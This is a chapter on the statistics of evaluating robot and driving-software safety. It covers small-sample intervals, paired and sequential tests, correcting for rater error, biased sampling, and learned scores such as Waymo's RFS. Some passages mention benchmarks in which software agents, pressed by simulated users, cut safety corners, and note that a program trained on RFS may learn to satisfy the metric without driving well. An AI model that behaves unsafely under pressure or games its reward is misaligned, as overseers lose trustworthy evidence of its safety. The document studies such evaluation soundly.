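The notes on the failures were more useful than the success rates. In six of its seven failures, A failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. B picked up the bar in all 20 runs, but in six it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

Even a seemingly large difference in success rates can be weak evidence when there are few runs. In the same work's pancake-flipping task, one program succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17. Assuming beforehand that every success rate was equally likely, the researchers calculated an 11% probability that the second program was better. They found that with ten times as many runs and the same success rates, this probability would fall to nearly zero.

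Matched starting conditions keep one program from getting easier cases than another. When two programs folded shirts from five starting arrangements, both always succeeded from three of them and mostly failed from another. An evaluator who drew the arrangements separately for each program could easily have picked the wrong winner. Matching also lets evaluators notice when something else has changed. From the same arrangements, one program succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before somebody reorganised the laboratory and in none of 8 afterwards. Evaluators should therefore alternate between programs within one session.

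### How often robot studies give the numbers

Readers can't calculate an interval without the number of runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands that learn to handle objects. Of the 89 that reported tests on a real robot, 19 didn't give the number of runs. Another 39 gave the number of runs behind each rate, most often 10, with a median of 15. Nine successes in 10 runs give a Wilson interval of 60% to 98%.

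The review's introduction gives a starker figure, that only 70 of 113 papers state a number of runs, but 24 of the other 43 did not use a real robot. Abuelsamen first recorded 34 papers that used a real robot but gave no number of runs. A second reading cut this to 19, because the original form had room for only one number and missed counts that were reported task by task. The review warns that its figures may still make the field look worse than it is. It also describes the pancake example as 20 runs per program, when the actual numbers were 18 and 17.

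The review recommends about 100 real runs to estimate a single success rate, which gives a margin of about ±10 points when the rate is near 50%. That is reasonable for a robot hand that succeeds on half its grasps, but far too coarse to tell whether a delivery robot is safe on 95% or 99% of its trips.

### Mulligan and paired tests

*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of a paired comparison, although it measured task success, not safety. Its method retrains a robot arm partly on the starting positions from which the arm failed. The paper compares this method with a baseline that used randomly chosen starting positions.

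In each round of testing, an operator followed a printed diagram to place the objects in 50 positions that neither program had trained on. From each position, the operator ran all the programs under anonymous labels, which changed from one position to the next. The researchers matched labels to programs only after the session. They published video of 2,550 test runs.

A paired test uses only the positions from which the two programs had different results. If the programs are equally good, each of these positions is equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. The table below gives the final-round results. Its fourth and fifth columns follow from the published success counts and p-values.

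| Task | Baseline successes (of 50) | Mulligan successes (of 50) | Only Mulligan succeeded | Only the baseline succeeded | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a marker in a holder | 21 | 38 | 22 | 5 | 0.0015 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 31 | 36 | 12 | 7 | 0.36 |
| Fix a cable in two clips | 9 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |

The paper's summary reports gains of 10 to 34 percentage points, but only the 34-point gain is convincing by itself. Ankile and colleagues also pooled all rounds for a simpler version of their method, which gave p-values of 0.0019, 0.0007 and 0.036. The last p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the cable task's 300 pairs as independent when they are clustered, with the same 50 positions used in six rounds.

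The researchers also ran only one data-collection campaign per method on the real robot. Their tests show that one set of trained programs did better than another, but not that the same method would do better after a second campaign. Even one unchanged program's results varied, with 29, 23 and 25 successes out of 50 in three sessions with new positions.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed, depending on how often the two robots' results differ. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference with the usual 80% probability, assuming that results differ in 30% of pairs. Two unmatched sets would need nearly 100 runs each. In the Mulligan marker task, results differed in 27 of 50 pairs (54%). At that rate the same formula gives 104 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of runs. The nut and cable tasks, where results differed in 38% and 32%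 of pairs, would need 73 and 61 pairs.

The delivery robot's operator can test both software versions on the same route, at the same hour and with the same load, but not with the same pedestrians. Alternating the versions on the same pavement still helps because it spreads rain, crowds and roadworks over both.

### Stopping early

Testing is expensive, so engineers like to check results as they come in and stop once one version is clearly ahead. With an ordinary test, this makes false winners more likely. If two versions are equally good, checking at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of finding a difference at least once from 5% to about 19%.

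Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test that allows a check after every run. It works like a bet on the new version:

1. Start with 1 unit of evidence.
2. Run both versions once and give each run a score from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the evidence by 1 + ξ × (new score − old score), where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier results.
4. Stop and declare the new version better if the evidence reaches 20. Otherwise repeat from step 2, up to a limit set in advance.

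If the new version is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. With a fixed stake of 0.5 and scores of 0 or 1, each win multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Eight wins without a loss are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. One loss raises the requirement to ten wins. The actual procedure keeps adjusting the stake to reach a decision sooner.

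Snyder and colleagues applied it to recorded results from an earlier comparison of two robot programs, with five tasks on real robots and five in simulation. They counted the runs that each method would have needed:

| | Original plan | Best sequential test on success or failure | New test on partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

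Partial credit, such as the share of subtasks that the robot completed, accounts for most of the further reduction in runs. An older sequential test did equally well with the same scores, needing 260 runs on real robots and 604 in simulation. In a simulated fruit-separating task, yes-or-no results required 77 runs per program (80 according to the 2026 review), while partial credit required only 18. One task in each setting remained undecided under every method.

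Graded severity could speed up a comparison of two delivery robots in the same way, but it would change what the comparison measures. One robot can have a lower average severity than the other and still cause more life-threatening near misses, if it causes far fewer minor ones. The test also needs independent trials, so each step should compare two trajectories rather than two segments.

### Many versions and many kinds of situation

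Each additional comparison adds another chance of declaring a false winner. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. Snyder and colleagues used it with their test to rank four programs from RoboArena, which required six pairwise comparisons. They separated all four after 1,419 runs. The older sequential test took 1,881 runs and still couldn't separate two of them.

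Splitting results by category of situation adds comparisons faster than testing new versions does. Bench2Drive has 44 kinds of scenario with five routes each. If an engineer compared two equally good cars in each category at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be about 90%. Correcting for this by dividing 5% by 44 gives a level of 0.11% for each category. But with only five routes, McNemar's test can't reach even the 5% level, because the most one-sided result, five to none, has a p-value of 0.0625. Reaching 0.11% takes at least 11 routes that all favour the same car.

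The rule of three isn't accurate for such small numbers, but the exact calculation also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If five out of five routes are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. An operator who cares about a particular situation, such as schools at closing time, should name it before testing and record enough trajectories there. Searching all the categories afterwards can suggest where to test next, but a low score found that way needs new recordings to confirm it.

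### How many trajectories does "at least 99%" need?

Suppose the operator improves the delivery robot and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of its trajectories are acceptable. A robot that only just misses this standard should have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test. If the test allows no failures, the operator needs the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is 299. If it allows one failure, the chances of none and of exactly one have to add up to at most 0.05:

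0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The table also gives the chance that a robot better than the standard would pass.

| Failures allowed | Independent trajectories | Recording time | Chance of passing if 99.5% are truly acceptable | Chance of passing if 99.9% are truly acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 12.5 hours | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 19.7 hours | 32% | 92% |
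| 2 | 628 | 26.2 hours | 39% | 97% |

The test that allows no failures needs the fewest recordings, but a robot with half the permitted failure rate would fail it nearly four times out of five. An operator who expects the robot to be only slightly better than the standard should plan a test that uses more recordings and allows some failures.

The operator has to choose the row before recording starts. Someone who plans for 299 trajectories, sees one failure and then continues to 473 gives the robot two chances to pass. A robot with exactly 99% acceptable trajectories would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

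The trajectories also have to be independent. If the operator records ten a day and those from the same day have a correlation ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the test that allows no failures needs about 570 trajectories instead of 299. The value of ρ has to come from earlier recordings, because a set without failures can't show whether failures cluster.

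## What can bias the fraction even when the sample is large?

Recording more trajectories narrows the interval around an acceptable fraction but doesn't correct recurring errors. If one of the delivery robot's raters judged 100,000 segments instead of 1,000, they would still pass about 91.75% of them. If the segments were independent, the margin would shrink to ±0.2 points, and the interval would exclude the true fraction of 95%.

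### Correcting for rater error

An operator who knows how often raters make mistakes can work backwards from their flags. Flags come from bad segments that a rater catches and good segments that the rater flags by mistake. If "rate" means the share of unacceptable segments, then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

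observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gives this correction for medical tests.

One of the delivery robot's raters flags 8.25% of segments. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the correction gives 0.0325 / 0.65 = 5%, which is the true rate. But the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity:

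| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True rate implied by 8.25% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 5.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 5.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 7.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.93 | 2.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | Below zero |

Changing the sensitivity by 10 percentage points moves the estimated fraction by less than one point, while changing the specificity by 2 points moves it by about three. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 950 good segments, while sensitivity applies only to the 50 bad ones. The same 82 or 83 flags from the rater could consist of 35 real hazards and 48 false alarms, or of 14 real hazards and 69 false alarms.

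The last row is impossible because a rater with a specificity of 0.91 would flag 9% of segments even if the robot never did anything wrong. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the assumed error rates are wrong or don't apply to the set.

Their own example shows that the correction can depend heavily on a single test result. In a health survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The specificity came from another study, in which the test gave one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and below zero if one more of the 32 had tested positive.

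Combining the raters' labels before applying the correction reduces the effect of a wrong specificity estimate, provided that the raters' errors are independent. A majority of the delivery robot's three raters flags 4.6% of segments, which the correction also turns into 5%. If each rater's specificity is really 0.93, the same 4.6% implies a true rate of 4.2%, compared with 2% when there is only one rater.

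The correction can't recover hazards from a rater who flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by AI agents in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but a model judge (an AI model that labels behaviour in place of a person) found none. The formula then gives zero or less.

### Measuring the error with control items

The operator can estimate a rater's specificity from good control clips and sensitivity from bad ones, using better evidence, such as a contact sensor and a second camera, to determine which clips are good or bad. The operator can't estimate specificity from ordinary ratings because nobody knows for certain which of those segments are good.

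The delivery robot's protocol has 15 good and 15 bad clips, which is far too few for the correction. The margins below are for one rater and treat the 1,000 segments as independent. They use the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues, which adds the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity to the uncertainty in the flags.

| Good control clips | Bad control clips | Margin around the corrected 5% |
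|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | ±16 points |
| 100 | 50 | ±6.8 points |
| 500 | 50 | ±4.0 points |
| 2,000 | 50 | ±3.1 points |
| Error rates known exactly | – | ±2.6 points |

Most of the control clips should be good ones, because splitting 550 clips evenly between good and bad gives ±4.6 points, compared with ±4.0 for 500 good and 50 bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the same correction to model judges, also proposes a way to divide the control set that shortens the interval. With very few labels, the results can be useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the dataset's four corrected rates fell below zero.

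Control clips must also be as hard to judge as ordinary segments. If the operator uses only obvious cases, a rater might catch 95% of the near misses and pass 99% of the good clips, and the correction would then turn 8.25% into 7.7% instead of 5%. The operator would do better to draw control clips at random from other runs and have a panel label them without seeing the raters' verdicts.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to calculate an interval for a corrected figure. The researchers used a model judge to count how often reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resampled whole papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity to reflect the limited control data, and applied the correction. The delivery robot's operator could do the same with trajectories. The study's control set contained no pairs of human reviews,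 so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same on such pairs. An operator with only daytime control clips would have to make a similar assumption about night runs.

Comparing two software versions requires correcting the rate for each, and the uncertainty in both corrections adds to the uncertainty in the difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which compares AI systems under different conditions, corrected two rates separately and got an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for their difference. According to the study, more control data would narrow this interval but wouldn't show that the error rates apply to the set in question.

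### Leaving out disputed items

Some teams drop the items that raters disagree on. For the delivery robot, this would remove 167 segments and leave 833, of which all three raters passed 816. The operator would report that about 98% of segments are acceptable, instead of the 95.4% that a majority vote gives. The figure rises because about 19% of the disputed segments are truly unacceptable, compared with 2% of the others.

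The operator can show how much the disputes matter by counting all of them as unacceptable and then all of them as acceptable. The first count is the "any flag" rule and gives a worst case of 81.6%. The second is the unanimity rule and gives a best case of 98.3%. Dropping the disputes therefore gives a figure close to the best case. A senior rater could narrow the range with little work by settling a random 50 of the 167 disputes. If 19% of those 50 proved unacceptable, the estimate would be 95.1%, with a margin of about ±1.8 points from sampling the disputes.

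Dropping disputed items also makes a judge look more accurate. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on tasks such as updating a building permit while a simulated user pressed them to cut corners. A model judge labelled each trajectory safe or unsafe. To check the judge, two people independently labelled the same 160 trajectories and agreed on 128 (80%). The judge matched 78.1% of the individual human labels, but it matched the shared label on 85.2% of the trajectories where the two people agreed.

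When two people give opposite answers, a judge with only two possible answers always matches exactly one of them. The judge therefore matched 32 of the 64 ratings on the 32 disputed trajectories, whatever it answered. It matched both ratings on 109 of the other 128 trajectories, which adds 218 ratings for a total of 250 out of 320. If each disputed trajectory has a right answer, the judge's accuracy on all 160 could be anywhere from 68% (109 right) to 88% (141 right).

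*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another safety test for software agents, had far fewer disputes. Two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 trajectories, and the model judge matched them on 202 of those 210, or 96.2%. Including the six disputed trajectories would put the judge's match rate between 93.5% and 96.3%, so leaving them out hardly matters.

Agreement was probably higher in LPS-BENCH partly because its annotators used written criteria for each case. The cases may also have been easier to judge. Two of the three agents in the sample behaved safely in only about 5% and 15% of their runs in the main test, so many trajectories were probably plainly unsafe. The comparison doesn't show that one team's annotators were more careful.

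### Which behaviour gets into the set

Including a larger share of hard cases in a set can save raters a lot of time, provided the operator knows how likely each segment was to be selected. Suppose the delivery robot's operator records 10,000 new segments, of which 500 are truly unacceptable. The log shows hard braking or a person within 1 metre in 1,000 of the 10,000 segments. The operator picks 500 segments at random from these 1,000 and another 500 at random from the other 9,000. For simplicity, the raters make no errors.

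| | Alarm in the log | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded segments | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Judged segments | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Unacceptable among those judged | 205 | 5 | 210 |
| Recorded segments that each judged one represents | 2 | 18 | – |
| Estimated unacceptable segments | 410 | 90 | 500 |

The unweighted set is 79% acceptable. If the operator had picked 900 segments with an alarm and 100 without, it would have been 63%. As with DriveJudge's mined clips, both figures depend on how many hard cases the operator chose to include, so neither is a deployment rate.

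Weighting each judged segment by the number of segments it represents gives 500 unacceptable segments out of 10,000, or 95% acceptable. If segments are independent, the margin of error is about ±0.9 points, compared with ±1.4 for 1,000 segments drawn at random from the whole recording. The enriched set therefore gives a more precise estimate and is also better for finding faults.

Weights can't correct the bias if the developer picked the test scenarios by hand, because nobody knows how likely each situation was to be included. A situation the developer never thought of had no chance of being included. Samples used to check quality can have this problem too. Jia and colleagues had people review ten generated scenarios from each of 16 categories, taken in the order that remained after automatic filtering. If that order reflected the filter's quality scores, the reviewers saw better scenarios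 than average. The audit in LPS-BENCH drew its sample across risk types and agents without regard to the judge's verdicts.

Stopping runs early can hide failures. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, Jia and colleagues ran 180 scenarios with a limit of 4 exchanges, then restarted them with a limit of 10. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. For scenarios designed to reveal failures that build up over many steps, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The overall rise was 11 unsafe runs, and part of it may be chance because the scenarios were rerun from the beginning.

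With physical robots, the safety operator creates a stronger bias by pressing the stop button when danger is near. If an operator had prevented 20 of the delivery robot's 50 near misses, the recordings would show 97% of segments as acceptable instead of 95%. A segment with an emergency stop should count as unacceptable unless a review shows the stop was unnecessary. The report should also give the number of emergency stops.

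Failed recordings are rarely a random sample, since a collision can break the camera. Suppose the operator made 104 runs and lost four recordings, or 40 segments. If all 40 were bad, the acceptable fraction would be 91.3%, and if all were fine, it would be 95.2%. Chen and colleagues treat technical failures more strictly than most, excluding a failed run only if it contained no safety violation before the failure. This keeps a later crash from removing an earlier violation from the score.

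Weighting can help if the operator knows how the missing cases differ from the rest. In the HIV survey, 19 of 244 participants refused the test, and they were on average younger and more educated. Giving more weight to similar people who took it changed the corrected rate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. But weighting can adjust only for recorded differences, and an operator may not know what happened just before a camera failed.

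### Choices made after seeing the results

Even a complete recording with perfect verdicts leaves an operator room to improve the score. The following changes build on each other:

| Choice | Unacceptable segments | Acceptable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 50 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Count only near misses of grade 2 or 3 | 10 of 1,000 | 99% |
| Also cut the recordings into 5-second segments | 10 of 3,000 | 99.7% |
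| Also include equally long recordings from an empty depot | 10 of 6,000 | 99.8% |

Each choice has a plausible justification. Grade 1 near misses are minor, short segments locate faults more exactly, and waiting in a depot is part of the robot's day. But the fraction is biased if the operator tries several rules and publishes the one that gives the most favourable result. Confidence intervals don't account for this, and collecting more data doesn't correct it.

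The rule for combining answers can also change the fraction. The reviewers in ForesightSafety-SAGE rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on three qualities, and a review counted as a pass if all three ratings were at least 3. Of 320 reviews, 307 passed, which gives the published rate of 95.9%. The two reviewers disagreed on 13 scenarios, which accounts for all 13 failing reviews, so no scenario failed with both. Requiring both reviewers to pass a scenario would have given 91.9%, and requiring only one would have given 100%.

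The operator should therefore write down and date the rules before anyone sees a rating. If a rule proves unworkable, the operator can change it but should publish the results under both versions. It also helps to report how many verdicts would have to change to reverse a claim. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, one difference between two conditions would disappear if 7 of 600 labels changed, while another would disappear only if 50 did. The delivery robot's majority figure of 95.4% would fall below 95% if five verdicts changed.

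### Raters whose standards drift

Raters may also change their standard without noticing, depending on how much bad behaviour they have been seeing. The evidence points in two directions.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five experiments in which people watched road videos lasting a third of a second and said whether the driver needed to act at once to avoid a collision. In four of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in the other. People missed more hazards when hazards were rare. When participants learned after every clip whether they had been right, the share of missed hazards rose by 32 percentage points for the mildest quarter of hazards and 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. Without this feedback, their standard for reporting a hazard shifted less than half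 as much overall.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for rare targets. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, but not reliably worse at telling targets from non-targets. This shift was larger when people got feedback after every item. The shifts were largest in small studies, so publication bias may exaggerate the effect.

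The opposite happened in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018). Participants judged 800 computer-generated faces as threatening or not. After the first 200, the researchers made threatening faces rarer for some participants, who then began to call more neutral faces threatening. The same thing happened when people looked for blue dots among purple ones, even when the researchers warned them about the change or paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue.

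Robot raters usually get no feedback, like the participants in Levari and colleagues' experiments, but the videos they watch look more like those of Song and Wolfe, who found no such expansion in what people considered a hazard. Experience may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were less inclined to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices were more inclined to. None of these studies used untimed 15-second clips of robots, so an operator can't predict which way raters will drift.

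A small drift in a rater's strictness can hide a real improvement. Suppose a software update cuts the delivery robot's bad segments from 5% to 2%, and a rater who now sees fewer hazards becomes stricter, so that their specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 while their sensitivity stays at 0.70. The rater would flag 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.07 = 8.26% of segments, compared with 8.25% before the update, and the operator would conclude that the update had done nothing.

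Drift also affects control items. If half of the clips in a control session show near misses, raters may catch more of them than they would among ordinary segments, and the correction would use too high a sensitivity. Training can also have a lasting effect. According to Caruso and colleagues, a short block with frequent targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets in later blocks without feedback.

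The operator should therefore spread a small number of control clips among the ordinary segments, mix both software versions in one random order, and give raters no feedback during the main labelling. Showing raters the same few clips early, halfway through and near the end would reveal a large drift in their ratings, and the operator could then correct each period separately.

### A complete version of the claim

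The delivery robot's operator could replace "95% of behaviour was acceptable" with the statement below. It assumes that the 50 bad segments fall in 50 different trajectories and that the raters also judged 500 good and 50 bad control segments. The interval accounts for uncertainty from both the choice of trajectories and the limited number of control segments.

> Three trained raters with no stake in the result judged whether the robot put anyone at undue risk of harm. Without knowing the software version, they watched all 1,000 15-second segments of 100 trajectories. The recordings last 4 hours and 10 minutes, with 60% of the time on quiet pavements and 40% at busy crossings. By majority vote, 95.4% of segments were acceptable. Correcting for rater error gives 95.0%, with a 95% interval from 93.2% to 96.8%. The raters disagreed on 167 segments. Counting all of these as unacceptable gives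 81.6%, and counting them all as acceptable gives 98.3%. Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters was 0.27. The majority flagged at least one segment in 43 of the 100 trajectories. Two near misses could have caused life-threatening injuries. The robot was never stuck, nobody stopped a run early, no recording failed and no rater answered "cannot tell". We fixed all rules before labelling began. These figures apply only to this software version and this mix of places, and they do not measure how well the robot completed its deliveries.

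## How are human ratings extended to behaviour nobody has rated?

The figures in the operator's statement apply to 100 trajectories and one software version. After an update, the raters would have to start again, and a fleet making 1,000 trips a day would give each of them almost 70 hours of clips to watch every day. Developers therefore use existing ratings to score new behaviour. Some compare a new trajectory with ones that people have rated, and others use a model to predict how people would rate it. Both methods only estimate a human rating, so they add their own errors to the raters' errors.

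### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Waymo designed the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) for *WOD-E2E*, whose 4,021 recordings show rare situations such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. Labellers watch a recording to the end, then mark the critical moment. This is the earliest frame in which the event is visible, and the car has already begun to react. A program generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next 5 seconds, and raters usually see fewer than 12. They pick three, at least one of which must be a good choice, and score each.

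Raters deduct 2 of the 10 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more if a trajectory has several faults. They can see how other road users moved afterwards, so the outcome bias described earlier may affect their scores.

A driving program that competes on the dataset plans its own path from the critical moment. RFS compares this path with each rated trajectory after 3 seconds and again after 5:

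score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the number of points that raters gave the trajectory, and d is the new path's distance from it divided by a permitted distance. The permitted distance is larger along the road than across it:

| Time after the critical moment | Ahead or behind | To either side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 7.2 m | 1.8 m |

These limits apply at 11 metres per second or more. They shrink steadily at lower speeds, to half their size below 1.4 metres per second. The value d is the larger of the two ratios, along the road or across it. A path within both limits receives all of s, and each further limit's worth of distance divides the score by ten. RFS takes the highest of the three results at each of the two times, averages those two values, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

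Suppose a car is travelling at 6.2 metres per second when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. At this speed the limits are 75% of those in the table, which makes the limits along the road 3.0 and 5.4 metres. Raters gave 10 points for slowing down, 7 for moving into the next lane and 3 for carrying on. A new program stays in its lane and slows down only slightly.

| | After 3 seconds | After 5 seconds |
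|---|---|---|
| Distance ahead of the 10-point trajectory | 3.6 m | 6.75 m |
| d | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Score from the 10-point trajectory | 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 | 10 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.6 |
| Distance behind the 3-point trajectory | 1.5 m | 2.7 m |
| Score from the 3-point trajectory | 3 | 3 |

The 7-point trajectory is too far to the side to matter. The new path scores the average of 6.3 and 5.6, or about 6.0.

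### Problems with the score

The path in this example is much closer to the trajectory that raters disliked than to the one they preferred, yet it scores almost 6, which counts as safe and feasible, because *WOD-E2E* uses the best-scoring match. Two later papers, *MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) and *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), instead describe a rule that uses the closest rated trajectory. That rule would give this path a 3, which is then raised to 4. The two papers also use different formulas for reducing the score with distance. Waymo's server calculates the official test scores, so the discrepancy mainly affects teams that calculate RFS themselves, for example while training a program.

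The deductions for dangerous driving are small. A trajectory whose only fault is passing too close to a cyclist scores 8 out of 10, unless the raters decide to deduct more. A trajectory that brakes needlessly and drives too slowly also scores 8. A trajectory with one fault of every kind still scores 2.

Raising every low score to 4 hides differences among the worst paths. A program that turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left gets a 4, and so does one that carries on towards the pedestrian. A sensible but unrated path can also get a 4. Keskar and colleagues criticise the limit of three candidates because it leaves out many reasonable driving decisions. The floor also raises averages, so a program that scores 10 in nine situations and drives disastrously in the tenth still averages 9.4.

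RFS doesn't check for collisions. At 11 metres per second, a path can be 7 metres ahead of a trajectory rated 10 after 5 seconds and still receive 10 points. If the rated trajectory stops 5 metres short of a pedestrian, a path that ends beyond the pedestrian could also receive 10 points.

*WOD-E2E* reports no measure of agreement between raters, so it is unclear whether a second team would have given the three trajectories similar points. To validate RFS, Waymo's researchers showed that it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave one program more suitable training data, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. They also discussed individual examples. Neither check compares RFS with human ratings of the new trajectories, which it is supposed to estimate.

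### What the leaderboard measures

Li and colleagues list the scores of programs on the hidden test recordings. The last two rows come from Keskar and colleagues, who tested on the same recordings.

| Program | RFS |
|---|---|
| NTR, two models combined | 8.046 |
| RAP, several models combined | 8.043 |
| Poutine | 7.986 |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.528 |
| MTR-VP with camera images | 7.343 |
| MTR-VP with blank images | 7.341 |

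The program in the last row received no camera images, only the car's recent motion and whether the route went left, right or straight on. It still averaged well over 6 and came within 0.2 points of Waymo's baseline. Keskar and colleagues conclude that their program was making almost no use of its cameras. The result also shows how much of the RFS a program can get by continuing the car's recent motion. The choice of critical moment may contribute, because if the car has already begun to brake, its motion indicates part of what it should do next.

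First place is ahead of second by 0.003 points, which is too little to be evidence of better driving. When Li and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random starting values, the scores differed by 0.053 points (7.998 and 7.945).

Some teams also train their programs to maximise RFS. Poutine used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program tries many actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. A similar program, AutoVLA, was rewarded for staying close to the path the recorded car took, and reached an RFS of 7.56. *WOD-E2E* attributes most of the gap between the two programs' scores to the choice of reward. But the programs also trained on different data, and a third program of the same type, HMVLM, reached 7.74 without reinforcement learning.

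Once a program has trained on RFS, a higher RFS is weaker evidence that people would approve of its driving. The program may have learned to brake for pedestrians, or only to end up just inside the permitted distance from a good trajectory. People would have to rate the trajectories it produces to find out which.

### SN26, a model trained on ratings

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues trained a neural network, SN26, to predict the slider scores in SocNavData2026 without using reference trajectories. The dataset's rater screening is described in an earlier chapter. SN26 processes a robot's run step by step and produces one score from 0 to 1. Its inputs include the robot's position and speed, its distance from the nearest person, any collisions, whether it reached its goal, and numbers describing how urgent and risky the task is.

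The researchers tested SN26 on 211 trajectories that it had not trained on. They kept all variants of a trajectory in the same set, so that a run in the test set could not also appear in the training set with one wall removed. On average, SN26's predictions differed from a rater's score by 0.16, or 16% of the slider's length.

SN26's linear correlation with the human scores was 0.797. The hand-made measure with the strongest correlation, at −0.415, was the largest number of people within 0.4 metres of the robot at any one time. This comparison favours SN26, because it receives many of the hand-made measures as inputs and can combine them, while each measure was compared on its own. Comparing SN26 with a simple formula that added up the best few measures would have been a harder test.

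Part of the error of 0.16 comes from disagreement between raters. If two people give the same run 0.5 and 0.9, no prediction can match both. The 15 control questions allow a better comparison because many people answered each one and the researchers kept them out of the training data. SN26 missed the average answer to these questions by 0.053. Its mean squared error was 0.0053, compared with 0.0457 on the test set. If SN26 predicts average opinion equally well on ordinary runs, the remaining 0.040 of the test set's squared error reflects differences between individual raters, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. SN26 would then be closer to the average opinion than one additional rater.

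Fifteen questions are very few to support that conclusion. The earlier screening of raters had also made the answers to these same questions more alike.

A larger problem for a safety score is that SN26 predicts overall quality rather than safety alone. Retraining it without the collision data raised its average error from 0.160 to 0.190, and so did retraining it without the data on whether the robot was reaching its goal. A robot can therefore lose points for failing to reach its goal, much as it can for hitting someone.

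SN26 also learned from a narrow range of behaviour. All the runs took place in rooms with sides of 6 to 10 metres, at no more than 2 metres per second, and most were simulated. The delivery robot's operator would have to collect new ratings before using SN26 on a pavement, and then choose the slider position at which behaviour becomes acceptable.

### DriveJudge

SN26 needs thousands of ratings for one kind of robot. A general-purpose AI model that can already interpret images might need fewer, or none. Sun and colleagues tested this idea with DriveJudge. It keeps the rules of EPDMS, the driving score described earlier, and uses a vision-language model to decide which rules apply in a given situation.

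Annotators watched recordings of human drivers and answered one yes-or-no question: "Does the driving behavior follow reasonable driving practices under the current scene context?" They labelled 10,732 segments, from which the researchers extracted 33,577 windows of 2 seconds. Failures made up 15.3% of all windows and 23.3% of the 1,083 test windows.

DriveJudge works in three steps:

1. The model looks at four frames, each with a camera picture and a view from above, and calls each of seven rules "useful" or "questionable" for this scene.
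2. Ordinary programs calculate how well the car kept to each rule, from 0 to 1.
3. DriveJudge takes a weighted average over the useful rules only.

A car that moves into the opposite lane to pass roadworks might score 0 for lane keeping, 1 for time to collision and 1 for progress. With equal weights, the average is 0.67. If the model excludes lane keeping because of the roadworks, the average is 1.

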